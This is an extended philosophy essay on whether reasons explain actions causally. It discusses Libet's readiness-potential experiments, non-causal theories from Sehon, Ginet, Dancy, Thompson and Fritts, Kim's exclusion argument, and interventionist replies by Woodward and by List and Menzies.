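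The researchers could not measure the potential reliably for a single movement, so they averaged the recordings from each series of 40 movements. On average, the students reported wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before their muscles became active. In the 20 series that the researchers treated as the main test, the students said they had not planned any of the movements. In these series, the potential began about 535 milliseconds before the muscles became active and about 350 milliseconds before the reported wanting. When students remembered planning some of the movements, the potential began about 800 milliseconds before the reported wanting. In five other series without planning, it began only 87 milliseconds before the reported wanting, by the same measure of when it began.

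People find it hard to say exactly when they became aware of something, so Libet and colleagues also gave the students weak pulses on the skin at unpredictable times and asked when they felt them. The students' answers were about 50 milliseconds too early on average. Correcting for this makes the reported wanting even later and the gap bigger. The students also placed the moment they "actually moved" about 85 milliseconds before their muscles became active, which can't be quite right. But errors of this size are too small to account for the main result.

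The researchers concluded that the brain can begin to initiate a voluntary act before the person is aware of any decision to perform it. This conclusion could easily lead someone to say that the woman's brain decides to board a bus and she finds out afterwards.

### Averages and random fluctuations

Libet and colleagues assumed that when the readiness potential begins, something in the brain has started to bring about the movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012) proposed in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* that the readiness potential might instead result from the way researchers average their recordings.

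Suppose someone measures the height of the sea next to a harbour wall. She keeps only the measurements from the few seconds before water splashes over the wall, lines them up by the moment of the splash, and averages them. The average will show the water rising towards the top of the wall, even though no process aimed at a splash began a few seconds earlier. The water was rising and falling all the time, and she threw away the measurements in which it rose and then fell back. Libet's recordings were similar, since each one ended with a movement.

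In the model, a quantity *x* represents how close the motor system is to starting a movement. In each short period of time Δt, it changes by

(*I* − *kx*)Δt + random noise.

Here *I* is a steady push towards moving, which comes from the instruction to move at some point, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. The push and the leak balance when *x* equals *I*/*k*. If this value is a little below the threshold for moving, *x* fluctuates near it until noise takes it across the threshold, and then the person moves. Each value of *x* is close to the one before it, so *x* has usually been rising for a while before it crosses.

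Schurger and colleagues asked 16 people to do Libet's task 50 times each. On average, the participants reported feeling the urge to move 152 milliseconds before pressing a button. The researchers set the model's parameters to match how long people waited before moving. With the same parameters, the average curve the model produced was very similar to the readiness potentials recorded from 14 of the participants, from three seconds before the movement until 150 milliseconds before it (r² = 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

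They also tested a new prediction. In another 150 trials per person, a click sometimes interrupted the participant, who then had to press the button as quickly as possible. If activity in the motor system is always wandering up and down, some clicks will come when it is already close to the threshold, and people should respond faster to those clicks. As predicted, the voltage in the half second before the click was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. The participants could not have been preparing to respond to the click, because they didn't know when it would come. The researchers left out trials in which participants said they had been about to move anyway, and the fast responses did not come later in the trials than the slow ones.

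On this account, the early part of the readiness potential does not show that a decision has already been made. The commitment to move comes when the activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press, which is close to when people report the urge. Schurger and colleagues noted that they had shown only that the potential *could* reflect random fluctuations.

Other experiments suggest that random noise does not fully explain the brain activity that precedes self-initiated actions. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a target to appear on a screen, and compared trials in which they chose to skip the wait with trials in which they were told to skip it. Brain recordings became more alike across trials before the skips people chose, which suggests a consistent process of preparation.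 *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* reports that activity across the cortex predicted the animals' lever pulls three to five seconds in advance. These findings count against explaining everything by random fluctuations, but they do not show that Libet was right, because someone can be preparing to move without having decided to move now.

Researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential is. *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase* (Jeay-Bizot, Chishti and colleagues, 2026) describes its mechanism as a subject of much debate, and says that more recent interpretations treat the unconscious processes behind it as facilitating actions rather than directly causing them. Schurger co-wrote the paper, so this is not a neutral verdict. Still, the disagreement means that we cannot simply treat the start of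 the readiness potential as the moment when a person's brain decides.

### Which "why?" do the experiments answer?

If we ask one of Libet's students why she flexed her wrist, she will probably say that she had agreed to take part in an experiment and the experimenter had asked her to do it. If we ask why she flexed it just then, she will probably say "No particular reason". The experimenters had tried to make sure that she had no reason to choose one moment over another. *The performance of mind*, a 2026 review, points out that the students had consciously decided to make the movement before the readiness potential began. Only their awareness of exactly when they would make it came after that.

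The experiments therefore help explain why the movement happened at that moment and not half a second later. Schurger and colleagues ask the same question about someone drinking coffee while reading a newspaper. She puts the cup within reach because she wants to drink from it, and sooner or later she takes a sip. Random fluctuations may explain why she reaches for the cup at one moment and not another, but they would not explain why she reaches for it at all.

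Schurger and colleagues suggest that if a person is a bit hungry and a bit thirsty, fluctuations in brain activity may settle whether she reaches for a coffee or a muffin, as well as when she reaches. If she takes the coffee, she may have taken it because she was thirsty. But her thirst may not explain why she took the coffee *rather than* the muffin, since she was hungry too. In a case like this, neuroscience might explain something about what she did, and not just when she did it, that her reasons leave unexplained.

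The woman at the bus stop is different, because she would have let the bus go if her creditor had not been there. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019) compares arbitrary choices with deliberate ones and reports that the readiness potential was absent before the deliberate ones. The paper derives the same prediction from Schurger's model, since deliberate choices depend mainly on how people value the options and not on random fluctuations. If this is right, experiments in which students flex their wrists do not support conclusions about deliberate actions in general. *Action fluency and conscious intention* (2026) lists being responsive to reasons or directed at a goal as one of several features of voluntary action, and observes that most neuroscientific studies look at only one feature.

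Even if Libet's interpretation were correct, the student would still have flexed her wrist because she had agreed to. That explanation does not require a conscious urge to have set off the movement. Libet's result would be a problem for someone who thinks, as Descartes did, that each voluntary movement begins with a conscious act of will, but Hornsby does not think this.

But a fact about the brain could refute a reason explanation, even if no such fact could replace one. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that the woman's leg would have risen onto the step whatever she thought about the bus. It would then be false that she got on because of what she thought. Libet's results do not refute any explanation in this way, since the students would presumably have used their left hands if the experimenter had asked them to.

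### Does "She just can" end inquiry too soon?

A reductionist may still think that Hornsby gives up too early. Scientists have often explained what a whole does by finding out what its parts do. Someone who said that the heart "just can" pump blood would have missed everything physiologists have since learned about muscle and valves. Ryle and Wittgenstein wrote before there was any cognitive psychology, and we have since learned from computers new ways to understand how a physical system can do something intelligent. Perhaps Ryle and Wittgenstein thought that personal-level explanations could go no further only because nobody yet knew how to extend them.

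Dennett himself later proposed a way to do this. In the 1970s he described psychologists as analysing a person into subsystems and explaining the whole person's behaviour by how these subsystems interact. We can treat each subsystem as a little agent, or *homunculus*, with its own job, and explain it by dividing it into smaller and stupider homunculi. Presumably we eventually reach parts so simple that a machine could do their work, and then we no longer need to mention agents.

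Hornsby accepts that this can be a good way to do psychology, but she objects to Dennett's view of what it explains. He had come to think that we attribute beliefs to people in the same sense as to thermostats, because treating a thing as a rational agent helps us to predict it. If it is only *as if* people had beliefs, once we have explained why they behave as if they had them, there is nothing left to explain. But Hornsby thinks that people really do have beliefs. Her word processor behaved as if it believed that she wanted a capital letter after every full stop, but it didn't believe anything. We can describe parts of the brain in the same "as if" way to explain how a person can think and act, without saying that she is merely another system of that kind.

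This answers Dennett, but a reductionist doesn't have to agree with him about beliefs. A reductionist can say that the woman really believes that the bus goes to Westminster, and that her believing it consists in the way her subsystems work. The distinction between real and "as if" beliefs is therefore no argument against this kind of reductionist.

He can also ask why neuroscientists would have to stop at explaining people's abilities. An engineer who can explain how a calculator adds can also explain why it showed 12 when somebody typed 7 + 5. Suppose that neuroscientists understood how the woman recognises buses, remembers what she owes, and compares one wish with another. If they also knew the state of her brain that morning and what light reached her eyes, it seems that they could explain why her leg rose onto the step, and they might even have predicted that it would.

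Hornsby can accept all this. She denies only that the neuroscientists' explanation would tell us what we wanted to know when we asked why the woman got on. It might show that her leg was bound to rise, but not that getting on was a sensible way to avoid somebody. To see that, we would have to know that some of what the neuroscientists had described was her wanting to avoid her creditor. The reductionist thinks this would only redescribe the same facts, as when we say that a gas is hot after describing how its molecules move. Hornsby would reply, as she did about Jane, that nobody could give this description without the idea of a person. Both could be right, since we may need to understand people to recognise a fact that nevertheless consists in what their neurons do.

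## Can reasons explain actions without any causation?

Hornsby denies that reasons are items that produce actions, but she keeps the causal "because". Other philosophers give up the causal "because" as well. They have to explain what we learn from a reason explanation if we learn nothing about causes, and they have to answer Davidson's challenge.

In *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, Fritts describes a case that lets us compare their answers. A philosopher is buying eggs. She is making omelettes for dinner, and she is also writing a paper that requires an experiment with eggs. Either would be a good reason to buy eggs now. But she could do the experiment on any other day of her career, and she is buying these eggs only for the omelettes.

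### What the action was aimed at

George Wilson and Scott Sehon would say that she bought the eggs *in order to* make omelettes, not to do her experiment. Philosophers call an explanation that cites an aim *teleological*. Causalists give teleological explanations too, but they think an action has an aim because a desire or intention with that aim caused it. Wilson and Sehon deny that having an aim can be analysed as a kind of causation.

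In Wilson's version, someone who wants to make omelettes has a potential objective, and her belief that buying eggs would help gives her a partial plan for achieving it. If she buys the eggs because of this desire and belief, she is following that plan in order to achieve that objective. Speaks (2004), in *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism*, explains that Wilson doesn't think non-causalists have to deny that reasons are in some sense causes.

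Sehon goes further. He thinks that our behaviour has physical causes, but that we aren't trying to identify them when we say that someone is walking to the cooler to get a beer. Stoutland sets out Sehon's argument in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*. If physiology can give a complete causal history of our movements, then a desire can cause them only if it is a brain state. Sehon thinks desires are not brain states, so he concludes that they are not causes. Stoutland replies that this shows only that desires don't fill gaps in the physiological explanation, and that a different type of causal explanation could still mention them.

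To find out what someone was aiming at, Sehon thinks we should interpret her by two rules:

1. Agents act in ways that suit their goals, given their circumstances, what they are in a position to know, and what they believe and want.
2. Agents have goals that are of value, given the same things.

The rules also help to decide which things are agents at all. A heat-seeking missile turns towards its target, but Sehon thinks we can fully explain this by its causes. He says the same about wasps, which are unlikely to have a system of values. Cats behave in a more complicated way, and we can understand what is valuable from a cat's point of view, such as being fed or let outside, so Sehon counts them as agents. (Löhrer (2016), in *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, gives value a larger role and argues that a reason explanation cites the value towards which the agent's conduct is directed.)

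The rules have implications for what an agent would have done if her situation had been different, and Sehon uses these to answer Davidson. If the philosopher's partner had just become allergic to eggs, the philosopher would have left the eggs on the shelf, although her experiment still required some. If buying eggs today would have set the experiment back by using up the money she had saved for it, she would probably have bought them anyway. And if the omelettes had required butter, she would have bought butter. The account that makes the most sense of all this is that she was buying eggs to make omelettes.

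One of Stoutland's two objections is that people often act for a reason without aiming at any further goal. If a man waves because his friend waved at him, his reason is something that has already happened. Stoutland thinks that saying the man aimed to greet his friend only describes what he was doing and doesn't explain why he did it.

The other, more damaging objection concerns Sehon's claim that teleological and causal claims support different conclusions about what would have happened. "She bought eggs in order to make omelettes" implies that she would not have bought them if she had not had that *goal*, while "her desire caused her to buy them" implies that she would not have bought them if she had not had that *desire*. Stoutland answers that these differ only because having a goal is different from having a desire. Both imply that one thing would not have happened without another.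 Hornsby would call the teleological explanation causal, since having the goal made a difference to what she did.

Sehon can reply that these facts are only *evidence* of what she was aiming at. This reply would also help with an example from *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation* (Barry 2009). Robyn's cat is sitting on her keyboard, and Robyn is so afraid of the cat that there is less than a 5% chance she will dare to shoo it off. She decides to do it anyway, waves her hand, and the cat jumps down. In most very similar situations, she would have had the same goal and done nothing, but she still waved her hand in order to move the cat. Sehon can accept this if being aimed at something is a basic fact about an action. But then he has told us how to *find out* which reason the philosopher acted on, and has nothing further to say about what makes it the reason she acted on.

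### Norm and the Martians

Alfred Mele argues that having a goal and behaving in a way that would achieve it are not enough for acting. He imagines that Martians send signals that move the body of a man called Norm. If the movements happen to be ones that would achieve Norm's goal, he seems to satisfy Sehon's account, but it is hard to believe that Norm did anything. A causalist can say that Norm's own desires and intentions did not cause the movements, or did not cause them in the right way, but Sehon can't say this.

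Sehon replies by imagining benevolent, godlike Martians who want Norm's plans to succeed and always cause him to intend and do whatever suits his goals. Sehon thinks "Norm's agency is intuitively still intact" in this case. That doesn't commit him to saying the same about Martians who interfere on just one afternoon and happen to produce the right movements. If Norm's goals had required something different that afternoon, Norm would not have done it, so Sehon's first rule would not be true of him.

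This gives plausible results, but it does not obviously help Sehon avoid causation. Martians who want Norm's plans to succeed have to find out what his plans are and respond to them, so Norm's movements depend on his goals by way of the Martians. It seems more natural to say that his goals affect his behaviour indirectly than to say, as Barry does, that the two are not causally related in this case. If his goals do affect it indirectly, the Martians leave Norm's agency intact only when his goals make a causal difference to what he does.

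Barry thinks that Sehon faces a harder case when someone else supplies the goal. Evan hypnotises Marti into wanting to impress him and believing that he will be impressed if she buys hockey tickets, so she buys some. She satisfies Sehon's rules, since she would have bought baseball tickets if those had impressed Evan instead. Barry says she doesn't buy the tickets intentionally, but one might think that she does and that Evan has only deprived her of freedom or responsibility. Sehon may not want to say even that, because his later view implies, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Free Will and Action Explanation* explains, that the causal history of an action is irrelevant to whether it is free.

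### Ginet: intending something by this very action

Carl Ginet answers Davidson by looking at what the agent intends while she acts. On his view, the philosopher bought the eggs in order to make omelettes if, while buying them, she intended *by that very purchase* to make omelettes. This intention has to be about the particular action and accompany it, but it need not cause it. She also intends to do her experiment some day, but not by means of this purchase, so the experiment is not her reason for buying the eggs.

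Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, argues for a causal view but thinks that Ginet has met Davidson's challenge, and that he seems to have done so without assuming anything a naturalist has to reject. (Ginet is mainly concerned with free actions, and is willing to consider a causal account of others.)

Barry is less convinced by Ginet's account. He describes Andy, a terrible basketball player who throws the ball wildly, intending to score by that throw. The ball is going to miss, but an onlooker falls over laughing and hits the switch of a fan, which blows the ball into the hoop. Andy had the kind of intention that Ginet requires, but he did not score intentionally. Barry is right about that, but Ginet is trying to say when someone does one thing *in order to* do another, and Andy did throw the ball in order to score.

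A small change to the egg case causes more trouble. Suppose that at the till the philosopher thinks she may as well use two of the eggs for her experiment, so she intends this purchase to supply the experiment too. On Ginet's account, she is buying the eggs for both reasons. But suppose she would put them back if dinner were cancelled, and would not buy any extra eggs for the experiment. Then she still seems to be buying them only for the omelettes, and to regard the experiment as a bonus.

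Ginet could say that in this case she only expects to supply the experiment by making the purchase, and doesn't *intend* to. But the obvious reason to say this is that nothing she does in the shop depends on the experiment. If we have to use this kind of dependence to distinguish what someone intends from what she merely expects, it is no longer clear that Ginet has avoided relying on causation.

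### Dancy: the considerations themselves

Like most philosophers now, Jonathan Dancy thinks that people's reasons are considerations and not mental states. He adds that a consideration can explain what someone did even if it is false. Suppose Mary's reason for jumping out of bed is that there is a spider in her sheets, but there is no spider. Dancy thinks we can still explain her jump by citing the spider. If he is right, the explanation does not seem to be causal, since a spider that was never there can't have made a difference to anything.

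As with Othello, most philosophers would explain Mary's jumping by the fact that she *believed* there was a spider. Constantine Sandis argues that Dancy relies on facts of this kind without admitting it. If we said that Mary jumped because there was a spider in her sheets, but that it had never occurred to her that there was one, we would not have given her reason. Sandis concludes that how things seemed to Mary is a core part of the explanation, not just a background condition.

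In the egg case, Dancy can say that the philosopher acted *in the light of* the fact that her omelettes needed eggs, not the fact that her experiment did. This is true, but very close to what Davidson wanted explained. Fritts complains that if explanations don't have to be true, non-causalists never had a problem, since nobody denies that a false story can make sense of an action. That seems a little unfair to Dancy. He can insist that it must be true that Mary acted in the light of there being a spider, even though there was no spider, but he still has not told us what makes this true.

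Stoutland shares Dancy's view of reasons but thinks that they explain causally. In his example, Klaus gives money to a beggar because she is poor, as he thinks, although she may be a rich woman putting on an act. According to Stoutland, Klaus's reason is about the beggar, not Klaus's own mind. But Klaus would not have given the money on this occasion without that reason, so Stoutland counts the explanation as causal.

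### Thompson: being in the middle of something

If we ask someone why she is breaking eggs, she may say, "I'm making an omelette." Her answer mentions something else she is doing, rather than a desire, a belief, or anything that counts in favour of omelettes. Michael Thompson thinks this is the basic kind of reason explanation, and philosophers call his view *naive action theory*. This kind of explanation shows that an action is part of a larger action already in progress. In an example of Anscombe's, someone is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and pumping water because he is poisoning the people in a house.

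*Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements* points out that answers like "I'm making an omelette", which don't mention the agent's mind, seem perfectly good as they stand. A causalist may suspect that this one is short for "I want to make an omelette", but treating such answers as abbreviations may be mere prejudice. Thompson accepts that we can also explain actions by citing what people want, but he thinks these explanations depend on naive ones like the omelette answer.

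The view does not imply that the omelette will ever be finished, since someone can be making one and then drop the pan. But it raises the question of where the reasons end, since we can ask why she is making an omelette and then ask why again about the answer. Fritts finds it plausible that some activities, such as living a good life, are their own reasons.

The egg case is difficult for Thompson because the philosopher is both making dinner and writing a paper, and buying eggs would be a step in either of these larger actions. Thompson will say that this purchase is part of making dinner and not of writing the paper, but it is not clear what makes this so. Eric Wiland, who also defends naive action theory, says that the larger action explains the smaller one by putting it in context. Fritts points out that we can also make sense of an action by putting it in the wrong context. Anyone who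 knew about the paper could make sense of the purchase by mentioning it.

### Fritts: the structure of what someone is doing

Fritts tries to complete Thompson's account by comparing it with explanations in science and mathematics that don't seem to be causal. For example, the shapes of a square peg and a round hole are enough to explain why the peg won't go in. We don't need to know how anyone pushed it. Philosophers call this a *structural explanation*.

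In human action, she thinks, the structure is a *practical syllogism*, a pattern of practical reasoning that goes back to Aristotle. Here is the one for the philosopher:

- Activity: she is making omelettes for dinner.
- Means: omelettes need eggs.
- Action: she buys eggs.

In this version of the syllogism, the conclusion is her buying the eggs, not a judgment that she ought to buy them. The action's place in the structure explains it. We could write a similar syllogism about her paper, and its first two lines would be true, but Fritts says it would not describe how the philosopher's agency is actually structured.

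Fritts recognizes that she must explain why one syllogism, and not the other, describes the philosopher's agency. She appeals to facts about what the philosopher would do and say. If somebody asked the philosopher why she was buying eggs, she would say she was making omelettes. If her partner phoned to suggest something else for dinner, she might put the eggs back. If somebody asked about the experiment, she would say she really must get round to it this year.

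Sarah Paul objects that such facts can show that someone acted for a certain reason but can't make it true. She argues that we expect the philosopher to put the eggs back after the phone call because we assume that some causal process connects her dinner plans with her shopping. Fritts replies that this explains only why we *expect* her to put them back. According to Robert Stalnaker, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B happens in the possible situation that is most like ours except that A happens. David Lewis proposed something similar, and neither uses causal laws to decide which situations are most like ours.

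But this shows only that we can define such statements without mentioning causes, not that the dependence they describe is non-causal. Lewis himself analysed causation in terms of such statements. Fritts might say that the purchase depends on the omelette-making as a part depends on a whole. If someone had not been singing "Happy Birthday", she would not have been singing its first line, but the song did not cause its first line. That seems a good reply for some cases, but not for the phone call, where the philosopher hears that dinner has changed and puts the eggs back as a result.

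Bradford Skow has argued that almost every explanation of an event is at least partly causal, because it gives some information about what it would have taken for things to go differently. Fritts admits that if this is all "causal" means, her view seems to be in trouble. She answers that causal theorists of action, including Davidson, have usually meant that reasons *produce* actions. This may be true of them, but Hornsby also denies that one item has to produce another. So, despite Fritts's label, it is hard to see what she rejects that Hornsby accepts.

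Fritts also has to deal with backup reasons. Suppose the philosopher is buying eggs because she fancies the stallholder. If the stallholder had been away, she might have bought them anyway, to make omelettes. Fritts replies that the omelettes aren't moving her now, so something else would have to change before they did. In the situation most like the actual one, except that the stallholder is away, the omelettes still don't move her and she stays at home.

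Capraru describes a case that this reply doesn't fit. In it, he goes to the supermarket because it sells avocados at a discount on Thursdays. He is also running out of yogurt, but doesn't think about it. If he had heard that there was no discount, he would have looked at his checklist, as he always does when he isn't sure whether to go, seen yogurt on it, and gone. So he would have gone even without the discount, although the discounted avocados were his only reason for going.

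Sehon can handle this case more easily because he can consider more than whether Capraru would have gone. He can also point out that if a different supermarket had offered the discount, Capraru would have gone there. Fritts could use the same fact, since she allows many facts of this kind to count. But unless she also explains which facts matter, she may have to decide first what Capraru was doing and then choose the facts that fit.

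### Why do people so often do what they have reason to do?

Capraru thinks that the teleologists and Ginet have answered Davidson, but that we still need to explain why people do what they have reason to do far more often than we would expect by chance, and why we can use their reasons to predict what they will do. This is not surprising if reasons cause actions, but it looks like a huge coincidence if they don't.

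Wilson thinks it is a fundamental fact about agency that people won't even try to do something they believe would serve none of their objectives. But we also want to know why people usually do act once they have a strong enough reason. Capraru doubts that this tendency could be a fundamental fact, because it stops holding when people are tired. He imagines that after a bad night's sleep he eats a large pie meant for his dinner guests, then behaves sensibly again the next day.

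Ginet could say that intentions cause actions, and that we form our intentions in light of our reasons. Capraru replies that we would then need to know why our intentions fit our reasons so well. If our reasons cause us to have these intentions, then our reasons cause our actions after all.

Sehon says it is a "brute, irreducible fact" that people reliably follow the principles of everyday psychology, and admits that he has no explanation for it. He would like to explain it by physical science, but thinks he can't, because everyday psychology does not reduce to physical science. Stoutland agrees that it does not reduce, but criticises Sehon for leaving the success of everyday psychology a mystery. He thinks Sehon's mistake is to assume that any explanation would have to come from physical science.

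The psychologist Steven Pinker finds it amazing that two people can agree to meet in a Chicago bar two months later and then do it. He says nobody else can predict the paths of two distant objects so far in advance. Stoutland answers that we are predicting what two people will do after talking to each other, not the paths of objects. We can rely on such predictions because people make promises, plans and contracts, and understand that they are supposed to keep them. They also live in the same world and can see the same reasons for acting. He adds that the ability to give and understand reasons is part of being a person who can act intentionally, so it is no accident that these explanations work for people.

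This answer makes the meeting in Chicago much less mysterious, but it relies on the claim that each of them came because they had agreed to, and presumably would not have come otherwise. Stoutland can say this because he now thinks that reason explanations are causal, though not in the way explanations in physics are. Sehon can't adopt the answer so easily. If the agreement made a difference to where they went that evening, he needs to explain why this is not causal, and Stoutland has already argued that he can't.

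Davidson's challenge was only to say what separates the omelettes from the experiment. Wilson and Sehon can meet it if they treat the aim of an action as a basic fact, and Ginet can meet it if we can say what someone intends by an action without asking what her action depends on. Dancy and Thompson can describe the difference correctly, but they still need to say what it consists in. Fritts adds facts about what the philosopher would have done if dinner had changed, and Hornsby could take these to show that the "because" is causal. So it seems possible to answer Davidson without causation, but only by leaving unexplained why people's aims and intentions fit so well with what they do. The natural explanation is that people would have acted differently if they had had different reasons, which is very close to the causal "because" that Hornsby kept.

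## Can reasons be causes at the level of the whole agent?

If the woman at the bus stop had not wanted to avoid her creditor, she would have let the bus go. Hornsby relies on facts like this when she calls reason explanations causal. But what was happening in the woman's brain as she boarded seems to have been enough to make her leg rise. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that in that case her wanting or intending something contributed nothing to causing the movement.

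### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim was arguing against *non-reductive physicalism*, which combines three claims. Mental properties, such as intending to board a bus, are not identical with physical properties, because many different patterns of brain activity could each amount to the same intention. Mental properties nevertheless *supervene* on physical ones, which means that there can't be a mental difference without a physical difference. And mental properties are causes. (Philosophers say that the pattern which amounts to someone's intention on a particular occasion *realises* it.)

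List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, give a simplified version of Kim's argument, which we can apply to the woman:

1. Suppose that her intention to board causes her leg to rise.
2. If a physical event has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause. So some physical property of the woman, presumably a pattern of firing in her brain, is enough to make her leg rise.
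3. Her intention supervenes on this pattern but is a different property.
4. If one property is causally sufficient for an effect, no different property that supervenes on it causes that effect.
5. So her intention does not cause her leg to rise, which contradicts step 1.

Step 4 is the *exclusion principle*. Kim allowed an exception for cases with two independent causes, as when two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot. There we can ask whether the victim would have died if only one soldier had fired. The exception doesn't cover the woman's case, because her neural firing pattern guarantees her intention, so we can't ask what would have happened if the pattern had occurred without the intention.

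Kim's objection still applies if, as Davidson held, the woman's intending to board is itself an event in her brain. Kim can ask whether this event made her leg rise because it was an intention or because it was a certain pattern of firing. If it was only because of the pattern of firing, what she intended seems to have been irrelevant.

People who have never heard of Kim often reason in a similar way. In *My brain made me do it*, List and Menzies (2014) suggest that a version of the argument lies behind many claims that neuroscience threatens free will.

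Hornsby thinks that Kim's principles are about the wrong things. Boulders and people last through time and can survive changes in their parts, which we can overlook if we imagine the world frozen at an instant and identify a boulder with the particles that make it up then. Hornsby thinks that the physicalist's conception of causality leaves no room for things that last in this way, so we can learn little about ourselves from principles based on it. But some of the worry remains, because when the woman boards, the particles in her leg go up too, and we would like to know how her wanting to avoid somebody could make any difference to where they go.

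### Changing one thing to see if another changes

To answer this question, we need to say what it takes for one thing to make a difference to another. According to *interventionism*, an account developed by the philosopher of science James Woodward, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down doesn't produce a storm, so the needle's position doesn't cause storms.

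A change made in the right way is an *intervention*. It comes from outside the system we are studying and affects Y, if at all, only by changing X. Suppose we give patients a drug and they recover because we were kind to them when we gave it. Then giving them the drug was not a good intervention on how much of it was in their blood. Scientists randomise drug trials to avoid mistakes like this. Some now also intervene on the internal states of AI models to see whether the output changes. An intervention doesn't have to involve human action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*.

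We could intervene on the woman's wish to avoid her creditor by getting him to cancel the debt and letting her know. If she would then not have boarded the bus, her wish made a difference to her boarding, provided the news didn't affect her in another way, such as making her want to stay and thank him.

The definition uses causal notions, since an intervention is a causal process. List and Menzies report that Woodward accepts this and doesn't claim to reduce causation to anything else. Hornsby's account of raising an arm has a similar circularity, so a critic who rejects her account for that reason should be cautious about relying on interventionism.

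The method may seem unable to help with Kim's argument. We find out whether a drug works by holding other possible causes fixed, so finding out whether the woman's intention has any effect of its own would seem to require changing it while holding her brain state fixed. Nobody could do this, because her intention supervenes on her brain state. Does it follow that her intention has no effect?

An agent's reasons may be unable to change without some change in the states of her parts, but this doesn't show that her reasons have no effect on what she does. Suppose a shopper can't pay for her £23 of groceries because she has only £20. Nobody could change the total without changing the price or number of some item, but it doesn't follow that the total made no difference to whether she could pay. Woodward (2011) similarly argues in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that the usual exclusion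 arguments depend on mistaken assumptions about what we should hold fixed when we ask whether a supervening property has effects.

### When the intention makes the difference

This shows that the intention *could* make a difference. List and Menzies go further, arguing that it can make a difference when the firing pattern that realises it does not.

Stephen Yablo gives the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and nothing else. Someone shows the pigeon a crimson target, and it pecks. The target's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, but it would be misleading to say that the pigeon pecked because the target was crimson. The pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet target too, so the target's redness made the difference.

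List and Menzies say that one property makes a difference to another if and only if

- in every relevantly similar situation where the first is present, the second is present; and
- in every relevantly similar situation where the first is absent, the second is absent.

The first condition excludes causes that are not specific enough, and the second excludes causes that are too specific. Suppose a drug cures people at any regular dose of 150 mg or more, and a patient takes exactly 150 mg and recovers. Taking more than 50 mg fails the first condition as a cause of his recovery, because 100 mg would not have cured him. Taking exactly 150 mg fails the second, because 200 mg would also have cured him. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference.

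Suppose the woman's brain could be in any of four states as the bus arrives. In N1, N2 and N3 she intends to board, and in N4 she doesn't.

| Brain state | Does she intend to board? | Does she board? |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Yes | Yes |
| N2 | Yes | Yes |
| N3 | Yes | Yes |
| N4 | No | No |

She is actually in N1. Let's assume all four rows are relevantly similar situations. Her intention meets both conditions, since she boards in all three rows where she has it and doesn't board in the row where she lacks it. N1 meets the first condition but not the second, because in N2 and N3 she boards without being in N1. So her intention made a difference to whether she boarded, and her being in N1 did not, although it was sufficient for her boarding.

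The result changes if we ask about something more specific. Suppose she steps on with her left foot first, and only N1 would have led to her doing so.

| Brain state | Does she intend to board? | Does she step on left foot first? |
|---|---|---|
| N1 | Yes | Yes |
| N2 | Yes | No |
| N3 | Yes | No |
| N4 | No | No |

Now her intention fails the first condition, because she has it in N2 and N3 but leads with her right foot. N1 meets both conditions. The woman would probably agree that her reasons don't explain why she used her left foot. Similarly, Libet's students had a reason to move but no reason to move exactly when they did.

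The exclusion principle can therefore work in either direction. In the first table, the intention excludes the brain state as a cause, while in the second, the brain state excludes the intention, as Kim would expect.

Sometimes neither the intention nor its neural realiser excludes the other. Suppose that N2 and N3 are too unlike the woman's actual state to count as relevantly similar when we ask what happens if she intends to board. Then in every relevantly similar situation where she has the intention, she is in N1 and leads with her left foot. Both the intention and N1 now make a difference to her doing so, but the intention does so only because of how her brain happens to realise it. List and Menzies call causal relations like this *realisation-sensitive*. They prove that a higher-level cause excludes its realiser exactly when the causal relation is not realisation-sensitive, meaning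 that the effect would still have occurred under some small changes in how the brain realised the cause.

So whether intentions or their realisers make the difference depends on how brains work and on which situations we count as similar, and we can't settle it just by thinking about the concept of causation. The second dependence might seem to make the result arbitrary, but List and Menzies argue that we usually expect a cause to have its effect even when circumstances change a little. In an example of David Lewis's that they discuss, he writes a letter of recommendation that gets somebody a job. The person who would otherwise have got it takes a job in another city, marries someone there, and has descendants who eventually die. Those descendants would never have lived or died without the letter, but we hesitate to say that it caused their deaths, because so many small changes would have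 broken the chain. If we expect causes to be robust in this way, it is reasonable to ask what the woman would have done if a few of her neurons had fired in a different order.

Jäger, in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, raises two objections to List and Menzies' account and offers an alternative that casts doubt on their claim that the exclusion principle is false of difference-making. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, thinks that interventionism is the right way to answer Kim but that Woodward, List and Menzies get sidetracked by questions about multiple realisation. Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, defends a somewhat different treatment from List and Menzies', partly because he makes different assumptions about counterfactuals.

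### What the monkeys' neurons show

List and Menzies take their example from real experiments, which Woodward (2008) had discussed earlier in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*. Richard Andersen and colleagues at Caltech recorded individual neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for something. They hoped to build devices that would let paralysed people control machines by intending to reach. A computer program used the recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

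The researchers used average firing rates, and many sequences of firing can produce the same average. So if a monkey reaches for fruit, the exact sequence seems too specific to be what made the difference. With a slightly different sequence, the monkey would have had the same intention and reached for the same fruit.

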